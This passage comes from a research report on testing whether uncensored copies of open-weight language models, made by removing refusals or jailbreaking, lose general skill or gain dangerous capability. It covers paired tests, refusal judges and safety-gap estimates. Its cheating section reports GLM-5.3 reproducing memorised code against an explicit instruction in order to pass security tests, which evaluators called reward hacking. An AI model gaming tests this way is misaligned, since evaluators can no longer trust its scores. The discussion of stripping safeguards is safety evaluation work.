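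An accuracy score would not show most of this. Suppose prices rise in half of all cases and nobody can predict which. A model that predicts a rise 50 per cent of the time and one that predicts a rise 62 per cent of the time will both be right half the time, but they would invest a client's money differently.

In the simulation, no version did better than buying the shares and holding them. On the 20 largest companies, the altered Gemma gained an average of 0.57 per cent in rising weeks, while the original lost 0.04 per cent. In falling weeks, the altered model lost 0.61 per cent, while the original gained 0.05 per cent. The altered model was more exposed to the market than the original but no more skilled.

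General damage probably doesn't explain these shifts. Every version always gave its decisions in the required format, and the two versions of Qwen did equally well on every measure of instruction following. The altered Gemma did worse than the original on one measure. When prompted for an event that would change its decision, it gave a specific price or level 85 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the original.

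Fafuła also had two false starts because the versions differed in more than their refusals. A pilot compared an original and an altered copy that had been compressed in different ways, and it suggested that removing refusals also makes a model more confident. With matched, uncompressed versions, Gemma's stated confidence fell instead. Then Fafuła found that the altered Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a prompt in the form the model expects, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded the run and repeated it with the original's template. A tester who runs an uncensored release as supplied could make the same mistake and blame its effects on the missing refusals.

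The study can't establish that uncensored models in general are optimistic. It used one task, one language (Polish), one role and one 18-week period in which the market mostly rose. One publisher altered both models, so the effects may be specific to that publisher's work. Fafuła accepts that the optimism may be a general tendency to be positive or agreeable, unrelated to finance, which only a different kind of task could reveal. The study also lacks a control like the random edits in the study of six models, so it can't rule out that any comparable change to the weights would have shifted the bets.

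### Larger models and longer tasks

The largest model in Young's two comparisons has 32 billion parameters. OpenAI has tested its own gpt-oss-120b, which is more than three times as large. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) modified a near-final copy of the model so that it refused almost no unsafe requests. They report that the modified version could keep its scores on benchmarks such as the science test GPQA.

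This is good evidence that a large model can lose its refusals without noticeably losing general skill, but it doesn't show that the copies in circulation have kept theirs. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's own training systems and were imitating an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, so a hobbyist may do worse. The model also dates from August 2025, and the open-weight models that worry governments now, such as GLM-5.3, are much more capable.

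The developer of a Swiss open-weight model also tests each release candidate alongside a version without refusals before publishing (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). The tests cover weapons, disinformation and help with child sexual abuse, in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They are meant to confirm that the model lacks dangerous capabilities whether or not it refuses, so they don't measure lost general skill. But a team that already has both versions running could give them an ordinary mathematics or programming test with little extra work.

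There is even less evidence on long tasks. Young's 2026 tests limited answers to between 512 and 2,048 tokens, whereas an ExploitBench task can run to 300 turns. Small losses could add up over that many turns. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 0.1 per cent of its turns gets through 300 turns without one 74 per cent of the time, but at 0.2 per cent it does so only 55 per cent of the time. A short test could easily miss a difference of 0.1 percentage points, and nobody knows whether removing refusals causes one. A capable model may notice its mistakes and recover, which would reduce the effect.

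There is some evidence that removing refusals changes how models use tools, which are programs they can call to, for example, run code or search files. Models need tools for almost any long task. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that removal changed how often models called a tool at all by roughly 5 to 22 percentage points, increasing it in some model families and decreasing it in others.

An altered model that calls its tools too rarely could fail at a task it has the knowledge to complete, as GLM-5.3 did in the Japanese institute's first run. But the figures in *Behavior Beyond Text* come from refusal tests, so they don't show whether an altered model would finish fewer ordinary tasks.

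Most of the results also have not been independently repeated. The small changes in general knowledge are the best supported, since Young and the study of six models found them separately. The loss of 18.81 points in mathematics was measured once, on one copy. Young also made each of the 2026 copies of the larger models only once, and a second attempt at the same alteration might have damaged different skills or none.

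Those tests also ran with the models' reasoning switched off, so they answered without first working through the problem. People who want the best answers from a recent model usually leave reasoning on, and it can raise scores a lot, as it did in mathematics for OpenAI's larger open-weight model. Reasoning might help an altered model catch mistakes introduced by removing its refusals, or it might give those mistakes more steps to compound.

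## Which measurements would reveal lost skills?

The most reliable way to detect lost skills is to give the original release and the uncensored copy the same tasks under the same conditions and compare their results task by task. The tasks have to be hard and varied enough for damage to show. The tester also has to check how each model got its score, looking for refusals, which can be mistaken for lost skills, and cheating, which can hide them.

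### Running a paired test

A tester would work through these steps:

1. Find the exact original release from which the publisher made the copy, and record the version of both.
2. Run both at the same numerical precision, meaning the number of bits that store each weight.
3. Give both the same tasks in the same prompt format, with the same tools and the same limits on time and answer length.
4. Use the same sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and the same reasoning effort.
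5. Run every task several times on each model.
6. Mark all the answers with one checker that doesn't know which model wrote them.
7. Subtract the original's result from the copy's on each task, then average the differences.

Time and length limits need particular care. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* specifies that on CyberGym the model had unlimited time and could write up to 128,000 tokens. A tester who gave the uncensored copy a much lower limit could cut off answers that the original had room to finish.

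The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a word other than the most probable one. Setting it to zero makes answers nearly repeatable, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless people will use the model that way. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across them. At zero temperature, the model always answers correctly when that chance is above 50 per cent and never when it is below. This triples the part of the variance that repeated runs can't remove. In a paired test, an alteration that lowered the model's chance on one question from 51 to 49 per cent would then look like a complete loss of the ability to answer it.

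The answer checker also needs testing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, it trusted an automatic grader only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, recommends that testers also publish the score of a system that does nothing. In that study's own benchmark, contradictory answer labels had caused a correct and consistent judge to be marked wrong on nearly half of one group of items.

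Controls would show whether the test works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kaplan used them to study whether changes that make models run more efficiently also affect the quality of their output. Kaplan compared a model with itself, where any difference had to be noise, and included changes with a known effect, which the test should detect. For uncensored releases, the tester could run the original model twice under different labels and add a deliberately damaged copy.

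Kaplan also set in advance how small a difference had to be to count as no difference. Without such a limit, a tester can easily conclude that nothing was lost when the test was too small to detect a loss.

### Capability change and the retention ratio

The capability change is the altered copy's score on a set of tasks minus the original release's score on the same tasks, in percentage points. The retention ratio is the copy's score divided by the original's. If the original scores 80 per cent and the copy 78 per cent, the change is −2 points and the ratio is 97.5 per cent.

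The ratio is misleading when scores are close to what guessing would earn, which is 25 per cent on a multiple-choice test with four options. Suppose an original release scores 30 per cent on a very hard test of this kind, and its copy has lost all the relevant skill and scores 25 per cent by guessing. The ratio would still be 83 per cent.

Subtracting the guessing score g from both scores gives a better ratio, (A − g) / (O − g), which is zero for the copy that guesses. But this ratio is unstable when the original scores barely above chance. In the same example, a copy that scored 28 per cent would have retained 60 per cent of the original's skill and one that scored 29 per cent would have retained 80 per cent, yet on 1,000 questions a one-point difference is well within the noise. An easier test, on which the original does much better than chance, fixes this problem.

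Retention ratios are also unreliable on tasks that can't be guessed if the original model scores near zero. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once. If an uncensored copy completed two, its retention ratio would fall to 67 per cent because of a single attack. Testers should therefore publish both scores and the change in points, and treat the ratio as a supplement.

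### A worked example

Suppose an original release solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and its uncensored copy solves 780. The totals conceal how the individual tasks turned out:

| | Copy solves | Copy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solves | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Original fails | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

For each task, let d be the copy's mark minus the original's. Then d is −1 on the 60 tasks the copy lost, +1 on the 40 it gained and 0 on the other 900. The average of d is −0.02, or −2 points. The variance of d is 100/1,000 − 0.02², or 0.0996, so the standard error of the average is √(0.0996 / 1,000), about 1.0 point. The 95 per cent interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from about −3.96 to −0.04 points, so it just excludes zero.

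If the tester instead treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of tasks, the standard error becomes √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000), or about 1.8 points. The interval then runs from −5.6 to +1.6, which includes zero, so the same data no longer show a loss.

The intervals differ because much of the uncertainty in each score comes from which tasks happen to be on the test. A test with more hard tasks would have lowered both scores, but this shared effect cancels out when both models face the same tasks and one score is subtracted from the other. In Miller's general formula, the variance of the paired difference is the sum of the two separate variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks. Here the correlation between their results is 0.70, which makes the variance of the difference about 70 per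 cent lower than it would be without pairing.

Even the paired result is borderline. Young compared models with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. If the alteration had done no harm, each of those 100 tasks would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40, in either direction, would occur 5.7 per cent of the time, slightly more than the usual 5 per cent threshold. A careful tester would call this a probable small loss and run more tasks.

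A benchmark of about 2,000 tasks would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true loss of 2 points, if results changed on about a tenth of the tasks, as they do here. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is only about 50 per cent. This calculation, like any paired analysis, requires the result on every task, so readers of a leaderboard that publishes only totals have to use the wider interval.

### Repeated runs and related questions

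The example doesn't show that removing refusals affected 100 tasks. Models answer partly at random, so if the tester ran the original again, it might fail 45 tasks it had passed and pass 45 it had failed. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, states that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

Running each task several times reduces this noise. Miller calculates that if a model's chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across a test's tasks, two runs per task cut the variance of its score by a third and four runs cut it by half. However many runs are added, the reduction can't exceed two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of tasks. Repeats should help a paired comparison more, since pairing has already removed much of that variance.

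Testers also understate their uncertainty when they count related questions as independent. Miller examined a mathematics test that consists of 250 problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 questions provide less information than 2,500 independent ones would. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was 3.05 times as large. The problem is common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

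These intervals describe one copy, and repeating the same alteration can give a different result. Young repeated ten alterations of two small models, changing little except the random starting point. The share of harmful prompts that the copy refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. Skills might vary less than refusals do, but that isn't a safe assumption.

### Which skills to test

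A single benchmark can miss severe damage, since known losses have often been confined to one or two skills. A set of eight tests would cover the most likely failures:

| Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Hard reasoning | Small errors that spread through a long argument |
| Long agent tasks | Losing track of the goal, misusing tools or stopping early |
| Instruction following | Ignoring a required format, length or prohibition |
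| Long context | Missing or confusing facts that are far apart in a long document |
| Other languages | Damage that tests in English don't show |
| Calibration | Confidence that no longer matches accuracy |
| Endless repetition | Answers that loop or never finish |
| Accuracy on once-refused topics | Fluent, willing answers that are false |

The reasoning test should run once with the model's reasoning switched on and once with it off. If the copy scores lower than the original only when reasoning is off, the reasoning is probably compensating for some damage.

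Long agent tasks are the most realistic test of whether an uncensored copy can still do extended work, and the hardest to score. *GLM-5* (2026) reports one in which the model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GLM-5 finished with $4,432. If an uncensored copy finished with $3,000, that figure alone wouldn't show whether it had set bad prices, forgotten to restock or been unlucky. Testers should therefore also record intermediate steps and repeat the full simulation several times.

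Comparing a model's results on short and long tasks in the same subject would help show which skills it lost. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three suites that allow this comparison for hacking: bounded technical tasks, attacks with several stages, and open-ended research on real targets. An uncensored copy that matched the original on the bounded tasks but failed the longer attacks would have kept its technical knowledge but lost some ability to plan or recover from errors.

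Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. If a model and its uncensored copy are both right 70 per cent of the time, but the original always states 70 per cent confidence and the copy 90, their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.25 even though their accuracy is the same. In Fafuła's betting experiment, removing refusals raised one model's confidence and slightly lowered another's, which is a reason to check calibration for each copy.

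A test for endless repetition should let answers run to several thousand tokens and count how many never finish. Except in some control copies and copies made by other people, Young's software flagged at most 0.6 per cent of any model's answers as empty, repetitive or unreadable. But Young cut off every answer to the refusal prompts at 512 tokens, and two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals reached that limit, so some of those could have started looping later.

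Accuracy on once-refused topics is hard to compare because the original release often gives no answer. Testers can instead ask harmless factual questions about a sensitive subject, such as its history or the laws that govern it, that both versions will answer. They can also train a model to refuse a harmless topic, get past the refusals, and compare its accuracy with its accuracy before the training. In an experiment Young cites, jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92 per cent in models that refused harmless topics. Removing refusals from the weights may do less damage than jailbreaks, but the same design could measure that damage.

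This test would also detect a defence, cited by Young, that allows the removal of refusals but deliberately makes most of the altered model's answers to hazardous requests false. A model with this defence could pass all seven of the other tests.

Using many tests increases the risk of false alarms. If each of eight independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a change, an undamaged copy will fail at least one 34 per cent of the time. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, and Young does so when comparing refusal rates.

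### Saturated and contaminated tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and four other models a competition mathematics test, and all five scored at least 97 per cent. A damaged copy of a model could lose a lot of ability and still score almost as high on such a test.

Testers should choose tasks that the original model solves about half the time, because the same damage lowers the score more on those tasks than on ones it almost always solves. Suppose an alteration halves a model's odds of solving any given task. If the original solves a task 99 per cent of the time, its odds are 99 to 1. The altered copy's odds are then 49.5 to 1, so it succeeds 98 per cent of the time, a drop of 1 point. If the original solves a task half the time, the copy solves it a third of the time, a drop of 17 points.

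Difficult tests can saturate quickly. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios in an Irregular assessment, and GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar one, though AsiaOne notes that the two sets were not identical. Anyone who regularly tests uncensored copies would need to keep adding harder tasks.

A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. The model can then recall an answer without working it out. A paired test of the original model and its uncensored copy doesn't solve this, because the copy keeps what the original memorized. If removing refusals damaged the model's reasoning but not its memory, both versions would give the same memorized answers and the test would miss the loss.

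New tasks, written after both models were finished, are the best protection against memorised answers. When that costs too much, a tester can change the numbers or names in old questions and see whether the scores fall. If the original model drops from 90 to 70 per cent on the altered questions, its first score probably came partly from memory, and the tester should compare the two models on the altered questions instead.

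### Why cheap signals fail

People who remove refusals often check for damage with first-token divergence, which requires no tasks. It measures how much the original model and the altered copy differ in the probabilities they assign to every possible first token of an answer, averaged over harmless prompts. For each prompt, the divergence is Σ p log(p / q), where p is the original's probability for a token, q is the copy's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if the two models' probabilities match exactly.

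Young found that first-token divergence didn't predict lost skill. Across 56 altered models, its rank correlation with the change in average test score was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.29 to 0.24. A useful warning sign would have had a strongly negative correlation. The two models with the largest losses, including the badly damaged copy of Gemma-4-31B, were both within the study's limit on divergence.

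The first token of an answer is usually something like "The" or "To", however good or bad the rest is. An uncensored copy can start a program exactly as the original model would and still make a fatal error in line 30.

A measure that covers whole answers did better. Young took the original's answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated, token by token, how much less probable they were under each copy. The correlation between this full-answer divergence and the change in test scores was −0.48 (−0.66 to −0.24). That is strong enough to pick out copies for closer testing, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The measure also can't show how a copy continues after its own mistake, because the copy is given the original's words at every step.

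The other easily computed signal comes from a program that searches for refusal phrases. Young compared one with WildGuard, which reads the whole answer. When the program read the first 100 tokens, the average refusal rates across all 42 copies differed by only half a percentage point. The rates for individual copies differed by an average of 7 points, but the errors went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

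When the program read the full answers, it disagreed with WildGuard on 8 per cent of those from original releases and 28 per cent of those from the larger altered models. For eight copies that other people had published, the program counted 22.9 per cent of answers as refusals, while WildGuard counted 6.4 per cent. Many uncensored models apparently add warnings to answers they do give, and the program wrongly counts those answers as refusals.

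### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Refusals can distort even a test of ordinary skills, because original models also refuse some harmless prompts. Of the 42 copies Young made, 41 refused significantly fewer harmless prompts than their originals. A tester therefore has to record refusals separately from wrong answers.

Human labels show how far automatic methods can be trusted with this. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, six researchers labelled 7,040 answers to unsafe requests, and the team compared automatic methods with 4,400 of those labels:

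| Method | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.37 |
| WildGuard | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 0.79 |
| Language models trained on human labels | 0.81 to 0.84 |

The trained judges had an advantage because they learned from 2,640 labels in the same collection. They may do worse on answers from uncensored models, which mix warnings with help more often than ordinary models do. Even so, their errors can have little effect on a study's results. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, used one of these judges as the first stage of a biosecurity test and estimated that its mistakes changed their final measure by at most 1.5 percentage points.

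More recent judges do better. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a model's verdicts matched human ones on 95 of 100 answers, with a kappa of 0.86. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) tested a judge on answers from experiments that removed refusals, and it was right on 99 of 100. Both samples are small, and the second had equal numbers of refusals and other answers, whereas an uncensored model would produce few refusals. If 2 per cent of the answers were refusals, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise the measured refusal rate to about 3 per cent.

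The choice of judge can matter a great deal. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) had two people label answers to ten prompts from each of 20 models, half of which had been altered. The two agreed on 195 of 200 labels. The best automatic judge's refusal counts correlated with the human counts at about 0.98 and the keyword search's at about 0.75, while one open-weight judge's correlation was negative. These correlations compare each model's totals, so a judge could do well while mislabelling individual answers. Models were also poor at recognising refusals in their own answers, and worse after alteration, so a tester shouldn't ask an uncensored model to grade itself.

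Some models used as judges refuse to label certain answers. One small model in the SORRY-Bench comparison had a kappa of −0.51 when it had to reason before its verdict, because it often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to label the answer. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined a quarter of the items in one task and another declined none. The missing verdicts are unlikely to be a random sample, so leaving them out can bias the result. A tester can calculate the score twice, counting every missing verdict first as a success and then as a failure, and publish the range.

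The definition of a refusal also needs to suit the test's purpose. SORRY-Bench counts any answer without substantial help as a refusal, including nonsense. The judge's rules for hard cases in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) count a harmful answer without usable details as a refusal. Both rules make sense for measuring safety, but in a test for lost skills they would count gibberish from a broken model, or a vague answer from a weakened model that no longer knows the details, as a refusal. Such a test needs separate categories for refusals, wrong or empty attempts, unreadable output and answers cut off by the length limit.

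Humans should check a sample in any case. Young, who had no human labels, suggests having people read 100 answers on which the automatic methods disagree and 50 on which they agree. If the error rate is about 10 per cent, 100 answers are enough to estimate it to within about 6 points.

### Cheating

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 in October 2026 show that a correct answer can be poor evidence of skill. In one set, the firm planted security flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. According to Pogorelec, a review of the transcripts, done with help from an AI agent, found that the model had reconstructed code from memory in many runs, and that this contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can look for differences between it and the altered version. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the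 code is already in the weights.

Those tests had no rule against using memory. In a separate set, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced remembered code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the result a test rewards by breaking the conditions that make it meaningful. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code.

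If a model used its memory of the code and the rules allowed that, the evaluator should count the run as a success but mark it, and also report results on code the model can't have seen. The mark doesn't mean the model lacked the skill, because in some of Irregular's runs the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made. If the model used a method the rules forbade, the evaluator should count the run as a failure in the main score and as a violation in a separate count.

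Suppose a model and its uncensored copy each make 100 attempts on the same tasks. The original gets 50 right, 20 of them by a forbidden method, and the copy gets 45 right, 5 of them by that method. The copy scores 5 points lower if every correct answer counts, but 10 points higher (40 against 30) if answers reached by the forbidden method are excluded. Deleting the cheating runs would be a mistake because the two versions would then be compared on different tasks.

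Removing refusals might change how often a model breaks rules, so the same reviewers have to check both versions for cheating, without knowing which one they are reading. The raw score is still worth publishing because an attacker doesn't care whether a model followed the test's rules. What the model has memorized would also help against a target that runs well-known open-source code, though it would be little use against private software the model has never seen.

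## How can dangerous capability be estimated once the safeguards are gone?

No public test directly measures how much correct help a model would give with the most dangerous tasks, partly because anyone could misuse the answer key. Researchers instead ask safer questions about related subjects, test models on harmless subjects they have made them refuse, and set hacking tasks where a computer can check whether the attack worked. The results suggest that removing a capable model's refusals increases the danger much more than any loss of skill reduces it, but they don't give a reliable figure for any particular uncensored release.

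### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

The research organisation FAR.AI published *The Safety Gap Toolkit* in July 2025. It estimates effective dangerous capability with a simple formula:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

A direct test would give a model realistic harmful requests and compare its replies with expert-written answers. The FAR.AI researchers knew of no such test and thought publishing one could be a serious information hazard, meaning a risk of harm from spreading true information. They therefore measured accuracy and compliance on different questions.

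To measure accuracy, the researchers used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that tests safer knowledge in place of a dangerous skill. It has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and models rarely refuse them. To keep any remaining refusals out of the score, the researchers checked which of A, B, C and D had the highest probability of being the first token of the model's reply. They counted that letter as the answer even if the model would have started with a refusal.

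To test compliance, the researchers used 1,111 open-ended harmful questions written by a language model: 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. An automatic judge decided whether each reply complied. They published no answers to the questions, so this half of the test can't measure whether a reply was correct.

An invented example shows how the formula works:

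| | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Effective dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Uncensored release | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The safety gap is 0.58. The uncensored release is slightly less accurate than the original but scores about nine times as high because it answers so many more requests. Its accuracy would have to fall to about 0.07 for the two versions to score the same. Guessing alone would give an accuracy of 0.25, so at these compliance rates the uncensored release would score as more dangerous even if it had lost all the knowledge being tested.

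Reporting only one of the two versions would hide most of this. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI recommends that AI companies publish results from before and after applying safeguards, along with evidence of how well the safeguards withstand attack.

### Larger models have larger gaps

FAR.AI applied the formula to five Llama-3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with the harmful biology questions from typically less than 5 per cent to up to 95 per cent.

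Most of the original Llama models therefore scored below 0.05 regardless of size, while larger altered versions scored higher. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied much more often than the other Llama models even with its safeguards intact.

A developer who tested only original releases might conclude that its larger models were no more dangerous than its smaller ones, because refusals hide how much more the larger models know. If the score is compliance multiplied by accuracy, and both models comply with 95 per cent of requests once the safeguards are gone, a smaller model with 55 per cent accuracy scores 0.52 and a larger one with 85 per cent accuracy scores 0.81.

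These scores are inflated because the formula gives credit for guessing. A model that guessed every multiple-choice answer and complied with 95 per cent of harmful requests would score 0.24, far more than most of the original releases did. Correcting accuracy for guessing, with (A − 0.25) / 0.75, lowers the two scores to 0.38 and 0.76. The largest model then scores twice as high as the smallest, instead of about one and a half times, so the uncorrected formula understates the effect of size.

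The study covers only two model families, both with fairly simple safety training, and the researchers could alter only a compressed version of the largest model. It is unclear how wide the gap would be for a model whose safeguards were designed to resist tampering.

### When willingness and skill are linked

Multiplying a model's average compliance by its average accuracy gives the right share of requests it both accepts and answers correctly only if it is equally likely to know the answer to the requests it accepts and the requests it refuses. For each request, let C be 1 if the model complies and A be 1 if it would answer correctly, with each 0 otherwise. The average of C × A equals the average of C times the average of A, plus the covariance of C and A, which the multiplication leaves out.

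In the invented example, the original release answers 10 of 100 harmful requests. If those 10 are the mildest and easiest, it might get 9 right, for a true value of 0.09. If it answered them because it understood them too poorly to notice the danger, it might get only 3 right, for a true value of 0.03. The formula gives 0.07 in both cases.

This error matters little when one version refuses nearly everything and the other refuses almost nothing. The uncensored release answers 95 of the 100 requests and could answer 68 of the 100 correctly. It gives 63 correct answers if all 5 of its refusals are on requests it could have answered correctly, and 68 if none are. The original release gives between 0 and 10 correct answers. The true safety gap therefore lies between 0.53 and 0.68, and the formula's 0.58 is a reasonable estimate.

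The possible error is larger for a copy that still refuses fairly often. Sokhansanj's survey found 74.1 per cent compliance for uncensored models. At that rate, a copy with 68 per cent accuracy could have a true value anywhere from 42 to 68 per cent.

All of these limits assume that the model would be 68 per cent accurate on the harmful requests. FAR.AI measured accuracy on benign questions, and it acknowledges that the formula will overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering harmful ones.

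### Knowledge and practical help

Answering a multiple-choice question correctly also takes less skill than giving someone useful instructions. FAR.AI gave the Llama models 100 harmless trivia questions to answer in their own words, and another model rated the replies. Some altered versions scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse than their originals, although their multiple-choice accuracy had hardly changed. Other altered versions lost almost nothing. The accuracy figure in the formula would not have distinguished between these two groups.

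A harmful project usually also requires many correct answers. Suppose one requires ten, each independent of the others, and the user can't spot mistakes. A model with 68 per cent accuracy would get all ten right about 2 per cent of the time, so a score of 0.65 does not mean a 65 per cent chance of success. A user who can check the answers and ask again would do much better. The formula can rank models, but, like other tests without human participants, it can't measure uplift.

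The compliance rate is also becoming harder to measure. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, one of the study's four authors, discusses the problem in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. OpenAI now trains models to give a safe reply where they might once have refused. Asked how to build explosives, such a model may offer a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. A scoring program that checks whether a reply opens willingly would count this as compliance. It would overstate how much harmful help the original release gives and understate the safety gap.

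### Harmless subjects as stand-ins

To find out whether models lose accuracy on the questions they were trained to refuse, a tester needs questions that a model refuses but that are safe to mark. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, created such questions by making models refuse harmless subjects. In their experiment, which Young cites, jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92 per cent.

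The researchers tested models on primary-school and competition mathematics and on 1,000 biology questions from WMDP. They first recorded how many questions each model answered correctly. Then they made each model refuse the subject, got past the refusals with jailbreaks, and marked the answers again. Since every question had a known answer, they didn't need an expert or an automatic judge to assess the replies.

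The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. They instructed some models not to discuss the subject. They gave others additional training, after which those models refused about 95 per cent of the school mathematics questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model, they reworded the problems to trigger its existing refusals. A sum about apples might become a sum about bombs, with the same numbers and answer.

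The odd wording could have confused the model even without a jailbreak. As a control, the researchers also rewrote the problems to be about things like unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those the model could solve in that form.

The jailbreak tax is (B − J) / B, where B is the model's accuracy before it was made to refuse and J is its accuracy after the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answered. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of the school problems. The most damaging jailbreak had a tax of 91 per cent, so only about 8 per cent of the jailbroken model's answers were right.

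In one example, a model had to work out how much more one worker earned than another after 20 shipments. It correctly answered 20 kilograms when the cargo was harmless. When the researchers changed the cargo to drugs, it refused. After a jailbreak, it gave a detailed explanation that ended in the wrong answer, 7 kilograms.

Jailbreaks varied greatly in how much they reduced accuracy, and some barely reduced it. A jailbreak's success at getting answers did not predict how accurate those answers would be. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99 per cent of the time, yet accuracy fell by up to 26 per cent. The loss did not consistently shrink with model size or grow with problem difficulty.

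Scoring a jailbroken model only on the questions it answers separates its skill from its tendency to refuse. But if it answers mostly the easy questions, its accuracy will be overestimated and the jailbreak tax (the accuracy lost to the jailbreak) will be underestimated.

The large losses in accuracy probably don't carry over to uncensored releases. Seven of the eight jailbreaks changed the prompt, often by translating or rewriting the question, which is unnecessary with an uncensored model. The eighth changed the weights and mostly preserved accuracy, but that result may not carry over either, because this jailbreak only reversed refusals that the researchers had just added. A developer's safety training may be more closely tied to the model's other skills.

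The models are also old. In the interview, Gleave cites newer work by Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that the tax had almost vanished in recent leading models. He concludes that nobody should rely on the tax for safety.

The same design would work for altered weights. Nikolić and colleagues suggest developers could also give researchers versions of their models without safety training. Testers would then have a proper baseline and could use harmful tasks with checkable results, such as hacking.

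### OpenAI's worst-case study

Someone with a model's open weights can remove its refusals and, worse, train it to be better at a harmful task. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how dangerous the company's gpt-oss models could become if someone did this. They made versions of the larger model that were as capable as they could make them in biology and in cybersecurity, and OpenAI kept those versions private.

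OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered versions with other open-weight models and with closed ones, including OpenAI's o3, which was below the High level.

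The altered versions did worse than o3. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in cybersecurity or in biology and chemistry. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model roughly matched or beat gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

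This approach gives a rough upper limit, whereas FAR.AI's formula estimates what a model can do once it stops refusing. If OpenAI's specialists could not get the model to cross the danger threshold, a hobbyist who only removes its refusals probably won't either. But the limit holds only if the specialists came close to the best anyone could do, and OpenAI had an interest in the result because it wanted to release the model.

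Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models also has a weakness, because small advances can add up to a large one. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 2 points higher than the best one available, each can truthfully report a small advance, but together they have raised the best score by 20 points. A fixed threshold such as High avoids this problem.

The study's reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss, so developers would have to repeat the work for each major release.

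### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Testers can measure practical hacking skill more directly, because they can run an exploit and see whether it works. In an Anthropic study published on 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected cyber defenders because of its hacking skill.

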